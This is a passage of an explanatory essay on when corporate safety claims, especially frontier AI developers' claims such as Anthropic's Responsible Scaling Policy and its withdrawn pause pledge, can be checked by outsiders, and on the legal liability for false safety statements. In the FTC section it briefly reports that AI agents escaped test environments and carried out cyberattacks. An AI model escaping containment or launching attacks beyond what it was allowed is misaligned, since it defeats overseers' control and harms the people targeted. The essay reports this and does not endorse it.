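# What makes corporate safety claims checkable by outside parties

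## What a safety claim is and what checking one requires

A corporate safety claim is a company's statement about the safety of its product, its safety practices or spending, its future conduct, or who can overrule it. Makers of cars, medicines and toys publish such claims, and so do frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the people who rely on a claim are outsiders, such as investors, customers, regulators, researchers and the public, who have no right to see the company's internal records. The company usually knows more than they do about whether the claim is true, and it often benefits when they believe it.

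A claim is checkable if an outsider could show it to be false if it were false, using no more time and money than someone is willing to spend. This is separate from whether the claim is true, since a company can make a true statement that no outsider could test. Financial reporting has long faced the same problem. Robert Bushman and Abbie Smith (2003), in *Transparency, Financial Accounting Information, and Corporate Governance*, trace much of the value of company accounts to their emphasis on objective, verifiable outcomes, which outsiders can use to monitor what insiders do and say. Audited figures also discourage managers from exaggerating in unaudited statements, because outsiders can compare what a manager said about a product with the audited sales figure that follows.

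### Five kinds of claim

Safety claims fall into five kinds, which differ in what would prove them wrong. The AI examples here come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and has published documents containing all five kinds. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic issued the first safety framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

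Some safety claims describe the state of a product. If a maker of pressure cookers claims that the lid cannot open while the pot is under pressure, anyone can buy the pot and try the lid. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated in its policy's update log that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research. The public can use the model too, but this claim is harder to check because the threshold concerned the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

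Some safety claims are about whether a company followed a process. For example, a dairy claims that it heats every batch of milk to 72 degrees for 15 seconds. The evidence is in the temperature log, since badly treated milk may look like any other milk. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations of its models every three months. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished the latest round three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal. The public learned of these lapses from Anthropic's review of its own records.

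Some safety claims are about resources spent. A railway, for example, might claim to have spent a certain sum on track repair. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) estimates that one security standard would require roughly 5-10% of employees to work on security or "security-adjacent" tasks. Payroll records can show how many people a company employs, but checking the percentage also requires deciding which jobs count as security-adjacent. Even an accurate figure measures only effort, not how safe the result is.

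Some safety claims are promises about future conduct. A mining company might promise to withdraw its crews whenever methane passes a set level. Anthropic promised to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind.

Some safety claims are about who controls a decision. A ferry company, for example, might claim that the captain alone decides whether to sail in a storm. Since April 2026, Anthropic has stated that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, must approve the choice of external reviewers for certain safety reports. Legal documents can establish that such a power exists, but people may not know whether its holder would use it against management's wishes until the two disagree.

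A single sentence often contains several kinds of claim. "We test every model and would never release a dangerous one" combines a claim about process with a promise, and a complete set of test records would confirm only the first.

### Five conditions for a check

A safety claim is checkable when it meets five conditions: the claim is definite, evidence exists, an outsider can get the evidence, that outsider is competent and independent, and the company faces consequences if it is caught making a false claim. A developer's claim that its model gives no serious help to a person who wants to build a biological weapon could fail to meet any of these conditions.

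If "serious" has no fixed meaning, the developer can answer any damaging test result by saying that the help was minor. Anthropic's 2025 policy used a more exact threshold of significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making or obtaining such weapons and deploying them. The more exact wording did not remove the problem, and Anthropic (2026) reported when it announced version 3 of the policy that pre-set capability levels had been far more ambiguous than it expected.

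A claim may be definite and still lack evidence in either direction. Anthropic reports this problem in its account of biological risk. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. The company supported a longer trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Because the company itself cannot determine whether the risk is high or low, giving an inspector access to all its files would not settle the question.

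Outsiders may be unable to see good evidence even when it exists. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers use some systems only internally and offer others, with fewer guardrails, only to selected customers. Developers also withhold details of how a model might help someone make weapons, because publishing those details could help such a person. That is a sound reason for secrecy, but it still leaves the public unable to judge the safety claim.

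An outsider with access to the evidence also needs the skill to interpret it and the freedom to report it. A financial journalist with the full laboratory record could miss the one step that matters, and a biologist who depends on the developer for income might notice it but not report it. Anthropic's criteria for external reviewers address both problems, although the company still selects the reviewers. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue.

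Finally, if a qualified biologist proves the claim false but customers stay and no regulator acts, the developer has little reason to word its next claim more carefully. Brundage and colleagues describe the effect on a whole market, where responsible developers pay for real precautions while less careful ones spend less and make similar claims. Possible consequences for a developer caught making a false claim include lost business, departing staff and legal penalties.

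### Disclosure, verification, evaluation and audit

Writers on AI safety often use these four words loosely. Disclosure means that a company makes information available, whether or not anyone has confirmed it. The company may do this by choice or because it has a disclosure duty, which is a legal obligation to publish the information or give it to a named authority. A system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, is a disclosure even when it runs to hundreds of pages.

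Brundage and colleagues offer usable definitions of the other three terms. Verification determines whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the amount of computation used to train a model. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or the organisation behind it, and doesn't require a claim to confirm. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The purpose of an audit is to provide assurance, which is an independent party's stated level of confidence that information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. Some audits provide a higher level of assurance than others. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI audit" for work by third parties with deep access to non-public information.

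An outside laboratory might verify that a developer ran a test and obtained the score it published, without evaluating whether the test measures danger. Anthropic's policy provides for a similarly limited check. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, and the policy restricts that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result would support the claim that the company followed those procedures, but would provide little evidence about the model.

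### Why silence can reveal bad news

If outsiders could assume the worst about any company that keeps quiet, disclosure rules might be unnecessary. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out when that assumption is justified. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* is about sellers who know more than buyers, and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* treats the problem more generally. The argument rests on five premises.

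1. Each firm knows its own quality and holds proof of it.
2. Outsiders know that every firm holds such proof.
3. Showing the proof costs nothing, and no firm can forge it. A firm may stay silent but cannot lie.
4. Every firm wants outsiders to value it as highly as possible.
5. Outsiders know how quality varies across firms, and they value a silent firm at the average quality of all the firms they expect to be silent.

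Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every firm stays silent, outsiders value each one at 50. A firm of quality 80 then loses 30 points by staying silent, so it shows its proof, as does every other firm above 50. Outsiders can follow this reasoning, so they lower their value for the remaining silent firms to 25. Firms between 25 and 50 then gain by showing their proof. The average falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and after seven rounds only firms below 1 are still silent. This process, which economists call unravelling, stops only at zero, because until then the best silent firm is better than the average of the silent group and gains by showing its proof.

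Ronald Dye attacked the second premise in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Some firms have no evidence to show, and outsiders cannot tell such a firm from one that is hiding a bad result. Take 200 firms, of which 100 hold proof and 100 do not, with quality again running evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. The 100 firms without proof are silent whatever their quality, and they average 50. Among the firms with proof, those below some cut-off t also stay silent. There are about t of them, and they average t/2. The cut-off settles where a firm gains nothing by switching, which is where t equals the average quality of all silent firms:

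t = (100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t)

The solution is t ≈ 41.4. Firms with proof of a quality below about 41 therefore don't disclose it, and outsiders value every silent firm at about 41. A firm of quality 10 gains 31 points by staying silent. An excellent firm that never ran a test is undervalued because it has no proof to disclose.

The cut-off falls slowly as evidence becomes more common. It is about 24 if nine firms in ten hold proof, and still about 9 if 99 in 100 do. It matters more whether outsiders know that a particular firm has evidence. If a rule required every developer to run a given test, or to reveal that it had run one, silence about the result would be more informative, even if no one required the result to be published. A provision in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised in July 2026, works in this direction. The company must disclose the existence of each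 redaction in its public risk reports, so readers know that it holds something it has not shown.

The fourth premise can fail for safety claims too. According to Williams and Freund, one justification for Anthropic's 2026 revision was that the earlier policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because that finding would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. A firm in that position may prefer an unclear answer, or may put off the test that would give a clear one. Being able to choose ignorance gives it a further advantage over outsiders trying to interpret its silence, one that Dye's firms don't have because they lack evidence only by chance.

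Both models assume that firms make only true claims, backed by proof that cannot be faked. Without that assumption, a firm of quality 20 can announce a quality of 90 as easily as a firm that deserves the figure. Announcements then carry no information, and outsiders go back to valuing every firm at 50. The market pressure that Grossman and Milgrom described therefore begins only after a claim has met the conditions for a check. A promise cannot be proved on the day the company makes it, because it concerns future conduct.

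### A promise withdrawn: Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its policy, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling its models or delay releasing them whenever it could scale faster than it could comply with the matching safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to a British government initiative, described this pledge as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The policy also set out procedural measures meant "to ensure verifiable compliance".

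The May 2025 version, the last to contain the pledge, described how a pause would work. Anthropic would monitor each new model during pretraining, the main stage of training, and compare it with any existing model that required the higher security standard. If the new model was at least as capable and the standard was not yet in place, training would stop until the standard was met. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could first approve interim measures, and Anthropic expected to need stronger restrictions only rarely. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

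Before 2026, outsiders could check the written terms of this promise. Both the exception and the amendment rule were public. Under that rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. A careful reader could have concluded that Anthropic was free to withdraw the pledge, but could not have established whether the company would honour it. A conditional promise cannot be broken until its condition arises, and until then a company that would pause looks the same as one that would not. The condition depended on internal judgements about capabilities and safeguards, which Anthropic published in summary.

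Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the general pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. Two narrower commitments to delay remain, both for "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as able to compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed for as long as it believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay as needed to match their safety.

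While the change was under way, outsiders could do little more than compare the two texts. Anthropic kept the old versions online, but its update page, which offers marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions, has none for version 3.0. The 2025 rules required publication before a change took effect. Version 3.0 lists the same date for its announcement and for taking effect, and its own rule allows publication "prior to or on" the effective date. Records of the board's approval and the Trust's advice would be internal. The most important information, how close any model in training was to a threshold that might have forced a pause, would also be internal. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels, but only someone with access to its test results could confirm that.

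Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer pauses while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* relays an executive's remark to *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that its capability thresholds were ambiguous, that the political climate favoured competitiveness over regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards at the higher levels. On the last point it quoted a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls the strictest of RAND's security levels "currently not possible".

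Outsiders can test some of these reasons more fully than others. The RAND report and the state of legislation are public. The argument about rivals depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had paused, which nobody can observe. Anthropic had also reached a different conclusion about rivals in 2023, when it wrote in a footnote to the first version that danger from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own to pose a catastrophic risk. If the thresholds were so ambiguous that the company could not tell whether a model had crossed one, no outsider could have shown that a pause was due. By Anthropic's own account, then, parts of the old pledge could not be checked while it was in force.

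Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had. Williams and Freund noted that the exception had made every commitment conditional in principle, but also that Anthropic had given the impression that its pledge was binding and had not corrected it. They still preferred an open withdrawal to a promise the company would not keep. The policy's text supports them on the narrow point that the commitments were conditional, since Anthropic never promised to leave the policy unchanged. That is less reassuring for anyone who relied on the pledge to limit what the company would do under competitive pressure, when a limit would have mattered.

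Since the change, outsiders can check more about Anthropic's reporting but less about its future restraint. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, and outsiders can see whether it meets that schedule. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and keeps the old editions, so readers can see if a goal has been removed. The content of these documents is harder to check. External review is mandatory only when a report covers a highly capable model and contains significant redactions, and people inside the company's governance judge whether both conditions are met. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request a review. The remaining commitments to delay depend on Anthropic's beliefs about its competitors, which outsiders cannot inspect. By July 2026 Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, but no later event could prove that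 statement false, because a company can consider pausing and decide not to.

Williams and Freund suggest commitments that outsiders could check more easily, including a minimum level of staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals and board approval before the release of any model above a set capability. These commitments still concern the future, but as each quarter passes, an auditor could compare them with payroll records or board minutes.

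## What a false or misleading safety statement costs in law

Under American law, the consequences of a false safety claim depend largely on who relied on it. Securities law protects people who buy and sell a company's shares, and consumer law protects its customers. A few newer statutes, such as California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, apply directly to AI developers. Securities law has the most detailed rules about wording, and investors have used it after several industrial disasters. It compensates them for a fall in the share price, but people hurt in the disasters must rely on other branches of law.

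### Fraud under Rule 10b-5

The main rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, adopted in 1942. It can apply to press releases, interviews and sustainability reports as well as official filings. Suppose a listed maker of lifts announces that every lift it installed last year passed its brake test. A newspaper then reports that a third of them failed, and the shares fall from $50 to $40. An investor who bought at $50 must prove six things to win damages:

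1. The statement was false or misleading on a material point.
2. The company knew this or was reckless about it, a state of mind that lawyers call scienter.
3. The statement was connected with the purchase or sale of securities.
4. The investor relied on it.
5. The investor lost money.
6. The falsehood caused the loss, which means that the shares fell because the truth came out and not, for example, because the whole market fell.

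Scienter is often the hardest element to prove. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors must set out facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter before they can demand the company's documents. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Investors therefore need other evidence of what the company knew, and they often get it from former employees or accident inquiries.

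Investors can prove reliance more easily when a share is widely traded. Since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts have been able to presume that the market price reflects a company's public statements, so an investor who never read the announcement can still sue. This makes it practical for thousands of investors to sue together in a class action. The SEC can also sue, without proving reliance or loss. For some fraud charges, it needs to prove only negligence.

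A fact is material if it matters enough to a reasonable investor that the company must state it correctly. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh both its probability and its size. A 2% chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $20 million, which could matter to a company that earns $100 million a year but hardly to one that earns $50 billion. Because materiality depends on what matters to investors, a hazard that threatens the public but would cost the company little may not be material.

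### Section 11 and the registration statement

Before a company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement with the SEC, which includes the prospectus that investors receive. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 sets a much stricter rule for this document. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, people who acquire the shares without knowing of a material falsehood or omission in the document can sue every director and everyone who signed it. Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11* notes that buyers don't have to prove intent to defraud or reliance.

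If the lift maker put its brake-test claim in a registration statement, it could owe damages even if a clerk had copied the wrong column by mistake. Directors and the banks that underwrite the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. The company has no such defence. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the issuing company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

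Under Section 11, damages cannot exceed the offering price, and the company can reduce them by proving that something else caused the shares to fall. Buyers must also trace their shares to the faulty registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Tracing becomes difficult once the company's other shares trade in the same market.

### Praise, forecasts, opinions and silence

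Courts dismiss claims over "puffery", praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. The lift maker could say it is passionate about safety without much legal risk. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court said a health insurer's general statements about its commitment to compliance were a textbook example of puffery, even though regulators had found serious compliance failures at the insurer.

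The 1995 Act protects forecasts and plans. An investor generally cannot win a lawsuit over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without such warnings, the investor must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. This protection doesn't cover statements about present facts, statements in an initial public offering or lawsuits by the SEC. In an initial offering, companies must rely on an older doctrine developed by judges, under which specific warnings can protect them from liability for a forecast.

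In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court considered when a statement of opinion can create liability. Omnicare had stated twice in its registration statement that it believed it complied with the law, and pension funds sued, arguing that these statements were untrue (Berman Tabacco, *Supreme Court Holds That Statements of Opinion May Support Claims of Liability*, 2015). The Court held that an opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council*, 2015). An opinion can still create liability if the speaker did not hold it, if it contained an untrue supporting fact, or if leaving out facts about its basis made it misleading (Cleary Gottlieb, *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Clarifies the Scope of Liability*, 2015).

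The Court illustrated the last of these with a company that declares its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer. Investors would assume the company had a better basis for its view. They would not assume everyone agreed, so the company need not disclose that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved. *Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but several appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

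A company is most protected under Rule 10b-5 when it says nothing. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents, and its shares fell 41% in 2018 when it announced a drop in storage contracts. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, even when an SEC regulation required the company to disclose the fact. They can sue over a half-truth, which is a statement that leaves out critical qualifying information.

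A lift maker that publishes nothing about brake tests is therefore safe from this kind of claim, but one that announces that 900 lifts passed and leaves out the 300 that failed is not. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules, and Section 11 expressly covers the omission of facts that a registration statement had to contain. Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split* points out that the Court did not settle when a half-truth becomes misleading.

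### What changes when a company goes public

Rule 10b-5 also applies to private companies when they sell shares to venture funds or employees. In 2018, the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology and business.

Private companies avoid much of the remaining securities liability. They face no Section 11 claims because they have no registration statement for a public offering. They generally don't have to file the annual and quarterly reports that a chief executive must certify. Their shares also don't trade on the kind of open market that lets courts presume reliance, so each investor may have to prove that they heard and believed the claim. Outsiders who hold no shares can't sue any company, private or public, under these rules.

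Once a company is listed, a blog post about the safety of its products can affect the price at which thousands of people trade its shares, and each of them may have a claim if the post is fraudulent. Anthropic applied to the SEC in October 2026 to go public. Section 11 covers the registration statement for such an offering, including the prospectus.

### Massey, BP, Vale and Boeing

An explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Massey had repeatedly told investors that its rate of accidents causing lost workdays was better than the industry average. The federal mine-safety agency had issued more than 500 citations and orders at the mine in 2009. After the explosion, the agency found that the mine had twice as many accidents in 2009 as Massey had reported, and that managers kept a second set of books for hazards. In 2012, a federal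 court refused to dismiss the investors' Rule 10b-5 claims, and the company that had bought Massey later settled for $265 million.

Prosecutors also charged Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, over a statement to shareholders that the company did not condone safety violations and that "we strive to be in compliance with all regulations at all times". In 2015, a jury acquitted him of the charges over the statement but convicted him of conspiring to violate mine-safety standards. Criminal charges require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the acquittal is not directly comparable to the outcome of a civil case. But it is harder to prove that a company was not striving to comply than that it miscounted accidents.

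After a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP promised to improve process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks. It told investors that it was introducing a new safety management system across its operations. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. Investors alleged that the system did not cover rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon. A federal judge in Texas dismissed many of their claims but let some of those about process safety proceed. In 2015, an appeals court upheld his refusal to let people who bought shares before the explosion sue as a class, because their method of calculating damages did not work for all of them, since some might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk.

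BP paid much more for an estimate of the oil flow it gave after the explosion. It told investors that the well was leaking up to 5,000 barrels a day, while its internal data showed that the flow could be as high as 146,000. BP paid the SEC a $525 million penalty in 2012, and in 2016 it agreed to pay $175 million to settle with investors who had bought shares after the explosion.

The mining company Vale told investors that outside auditors had certified 100% of its dams as stable. In January 2019, its dam near Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed and killed 270 people. The certificates existed, but the SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated the audits, obtained certificates by fraud and known for years that the dam fell short of international standards. Vale settled with the SEC in 2023 for $55.9 million. A company's statement that an auditor has approved something can be true and still mislead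 if the company hides what it knows about the audit.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. A month later, Boeing said in a press release that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, an internal review had already found that the flight-control software involved posed a safety issue, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle SEC charges of negligent fraud, without admitting or denying the findings.

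Most of the statements that proved expensive included a detail, such as an accident rate, the flow from a well or a percentage of dams, that could be checked against a record. Boeing's sentence is an exception, since a comparison with every airplane ever flown sounds like ordinary boasting. But Boeing said it in answer to a question about one aircraft, when it already had a specific finding that was evidence against it. No court ruled on whether the sentence was puffery, because Boeing settled. The other three companies also settled, and settlements are weaker guides to the law than judgments.

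The sums were also modest for companies of this size. Boeing's $200 million was a little over one day of its 2021 revenue. In each case, the evidence came out because people had died and governments had investigated. Investors are much less likely to get the records they need when a false claim concerns a hazard that has not yet caused an accident.

### Four sentences an AI developer might publish

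"Safety is our priority" would almost certainly count as puffery. To challenge it, an investor would need to tie it to a more definite claim, such as a statement in the same document that the company never releases a model before its safety team approves it. An email showing that managers overruled the team would then be evidence that a factual claim was false.

"We believe our safeguards are adequate for this model" is an opinion, so *Omnicare* applies. The statement could mislead if the developer had never tested the safeguards, or if its own testers had broken through them in an afternoon and the company did not disclose it. It would not become unlawful merely because someone later defeated the safeguards. A developer can lower this risk by publishing what it tested and what remains uncertain, which also helps outsiders check the claim.

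A promise such as "We will pause training if our safeguards fall behind" is false when made only if the company doesn't intend to keep it, and an investor would need internal evidence to prove that. Dropping the promise later, as Anthropic did in February 2026, doesn't show that the original statement was a lie. The case would be much stronger if the company kept repeating the promise after its managers had secretly decided to abandon it.

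The statement "This model did not cross threshold X" gives an investor the strongest grounds for a claim, provided that X is defined. If X is a score of 50% on a named test and the model scored 60%, the statement is false, and the protection for forecasts does not apply because the test has already happened. If X depends on judgement, the statement is closer to an opinion. Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 4.6 depended on judgement, and the company disclosed that its assessment was partly subjective. Even an accurate score could be a half-truth if the developer did not mention that its testers had skipped standard methods for drawing out the model's full ability.

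An investor would still have to prove materiality and, under Rule 10b-5, a loss. Shareholders would care whether a model had crossed a threshold, because that might delay a valuable product or require expensive security. But if the share price did not move when the truth came out, they would have no loss to recover, however dangerous the model was.

### Arbitration and the investor's right to sue

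In September 2025, the SEC made it easier for companies to keep these shareholder disputes out of court. A registration statement takes effect 20 days after filing by default, but companies normally delay it and ask the SEC to approve a date they choose. For decades, a company risked being denied that approval if it had a clause requiring shareholders to resolve disputes through private arbitration instead of in court. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements* (2025) reports that the commissioners voted 3-1 to stop counting such clauses against a company.

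The SEC's *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers* (2025) bases the change on Supreme Court rulings that favour arbitration. In a 2013 antitrust case, the Court enforced an agreement to arbitrate individually even though each claim would cost more to bring than it could recover. The SEC reasoned that the securities statutes likewise do not guarantee an affordable way to pursue every claim. It took no position on whether arbitration clauses are good for investors, but conceded that they could deter or prevent some investors from suing.

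The effect is largest for small shareholders. If 100,000 people each lose $500, a class action can seek $50 million, but nobody would spend $20,000 on a separate arbitration to recover $500. Arbitration is also usually private, so outsiders may never see the company's internal documents or the reasons for the decision.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was the first major company to use the new policy in an initial public offering, according to Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer*. Under its bylaws, Section 11 claims go to a Texas business court, and Rule 10b-5 claims go to arbitration because that court has no power to hear them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*. The bylaws ban class actions in both places. The ban in court is more open to challenge because the federal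 arbitration statute doesn't clearly protect it. *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (Jarvis, 2026) reported that lawyers expected a court challenge and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

Mohsen Manesh, a law professor, told Consumer Finance Monitor that he knew of only one other public company that had adopted a comparable clause since the policy changed. Large institutional investors have objected to SpaceX's rules. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company were both formed, amended its corporate law in 2025 in a way that may prohibit such clauses, but courts have not settled whether federal arbitration law overrides the Delaware statute. The SEC can still bring its own cases regardless of a company's bylaws.

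### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices by both listed and private companies. Under its 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove intent or actual harm. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A developer that advertised a chatbot as "safe for children" with no supporting tests could therefore break the law even if nobody could show that the chatbot was dangerous.

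The penalties are weaker than the standard suggests. For a first deception, the FTC often obtains only an order to stop, because civil penalties usually require a breach of an existing order or rule. A second offence can be expensive. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion for breaching an earlier privacy order.

CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC opened an inquiry into AI developers in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed that AI agents, systems that perform tasks with little supervision, had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) says the inquiry concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. The inquiry also covers METR, a research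 group that both companies had used to analyse incidents.

On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators can use the incident records and marketing materials to compare what a company knew with what it told customers at the time. Other outsiders cannot make this comparison unless the FTC publishes its findings or files a case.

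On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from unnamed Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The demands are part of an investigation and are not a finding that anyone broke the law. Infobae reported that, as of 4 November, the agency had announced no formal action against Anthropic and no dates for the testimony.

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that they accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and several complaints concern its marketing of ChatGPT as safe for children under 13. The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product. These are still allegations, but the statements at issue resemble the advertising claims that consumer law has long covered.

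### Whether liability makes companies say less

A company that can be sued for what it says may decide to say less, or to bury each claim under warnings. Congress accepted a version of this argument in 1995, when it partly shielded companies' forecasts from lawsuits. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson, 2001) found that technology companies issued more forecasts after the change. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies tended to provide less information after investors sued them over disclosure. Both papers mainly concern financial information, so they are only indirect evidence about safety claims.

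Some of the safety statements that liability discourages are arguably worth little. If a developer drops "our models are the safest in the world" for fear of liability, outsiders lose a claim they could not have checked. Liability can also lead companies to give more detail, since they can correct a half-truth by adding the missing fact and protect an opinion by explaining its basis.

A risk warning can also mislead investors if it presents a known problem as hypothetical. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for warning that privacy failures might occur when it allegedly already knew of one in its Google+ social network. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. By the same reasoning, an AI developer takes a legal risk if it tells investors only that its agents might escape a test environment when it knows they already have.

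The objection is strongest for results that no law requires a company to publish. After *Macquarie*, a developer that publishes a detailed safety test gives investors a statement to challenge, while a rival that publishes nothing generally faces no claim under Rule 10b-5(b). Weaker penalties for false statements would reduce the first developer's disadvantage but would also make published results less reliable. An enforced disclosure duty avoids this trade-off by requiring both developers to publish.

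## What disclosure rules achieve: evidence across countries and from safety reporting

A disclosure duty makes a company easier to check only if the company obeys it and publishes something accurate enough to test. Most research on whether this happens compares different countries' securities laws, because those laws vary widely. There is less research on safety disclosure, and it comes mainly from American mines and factories.

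A company can follow a disclosure rule and still mislead people. In 1987 and 1988, the Dutch bank ABN Amro sold bonds guaranteed by Co-op AG, a German company. The prospectus met the Amsterdam stock exchange's requirements and contained audited accounts, but it left out 214 affiliated companies with debts of 1.5 billion German marks, as the law on annual accounts allowed. The bonds plummeted soon afterwards, when newspapers published bad news about Co-op. *What Works in Securities Laws?* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 2006) uses the case to show that investors don't always assume the worst about what a company leaves out, since people bought these bonds. The courts later held ABN Amro liable because a bank that sells securities must investigate the issuer for itself.

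### Securities laws in 49 countries

La Porta and his co-authors studied which parts of securities law help stock markets grow. They asked one lawyer in each of 49 countries to describe the rules that applied in December 2000 to a company selling shares to the public for the first time. They used the answers to build three indices, each running from 0 to 1.

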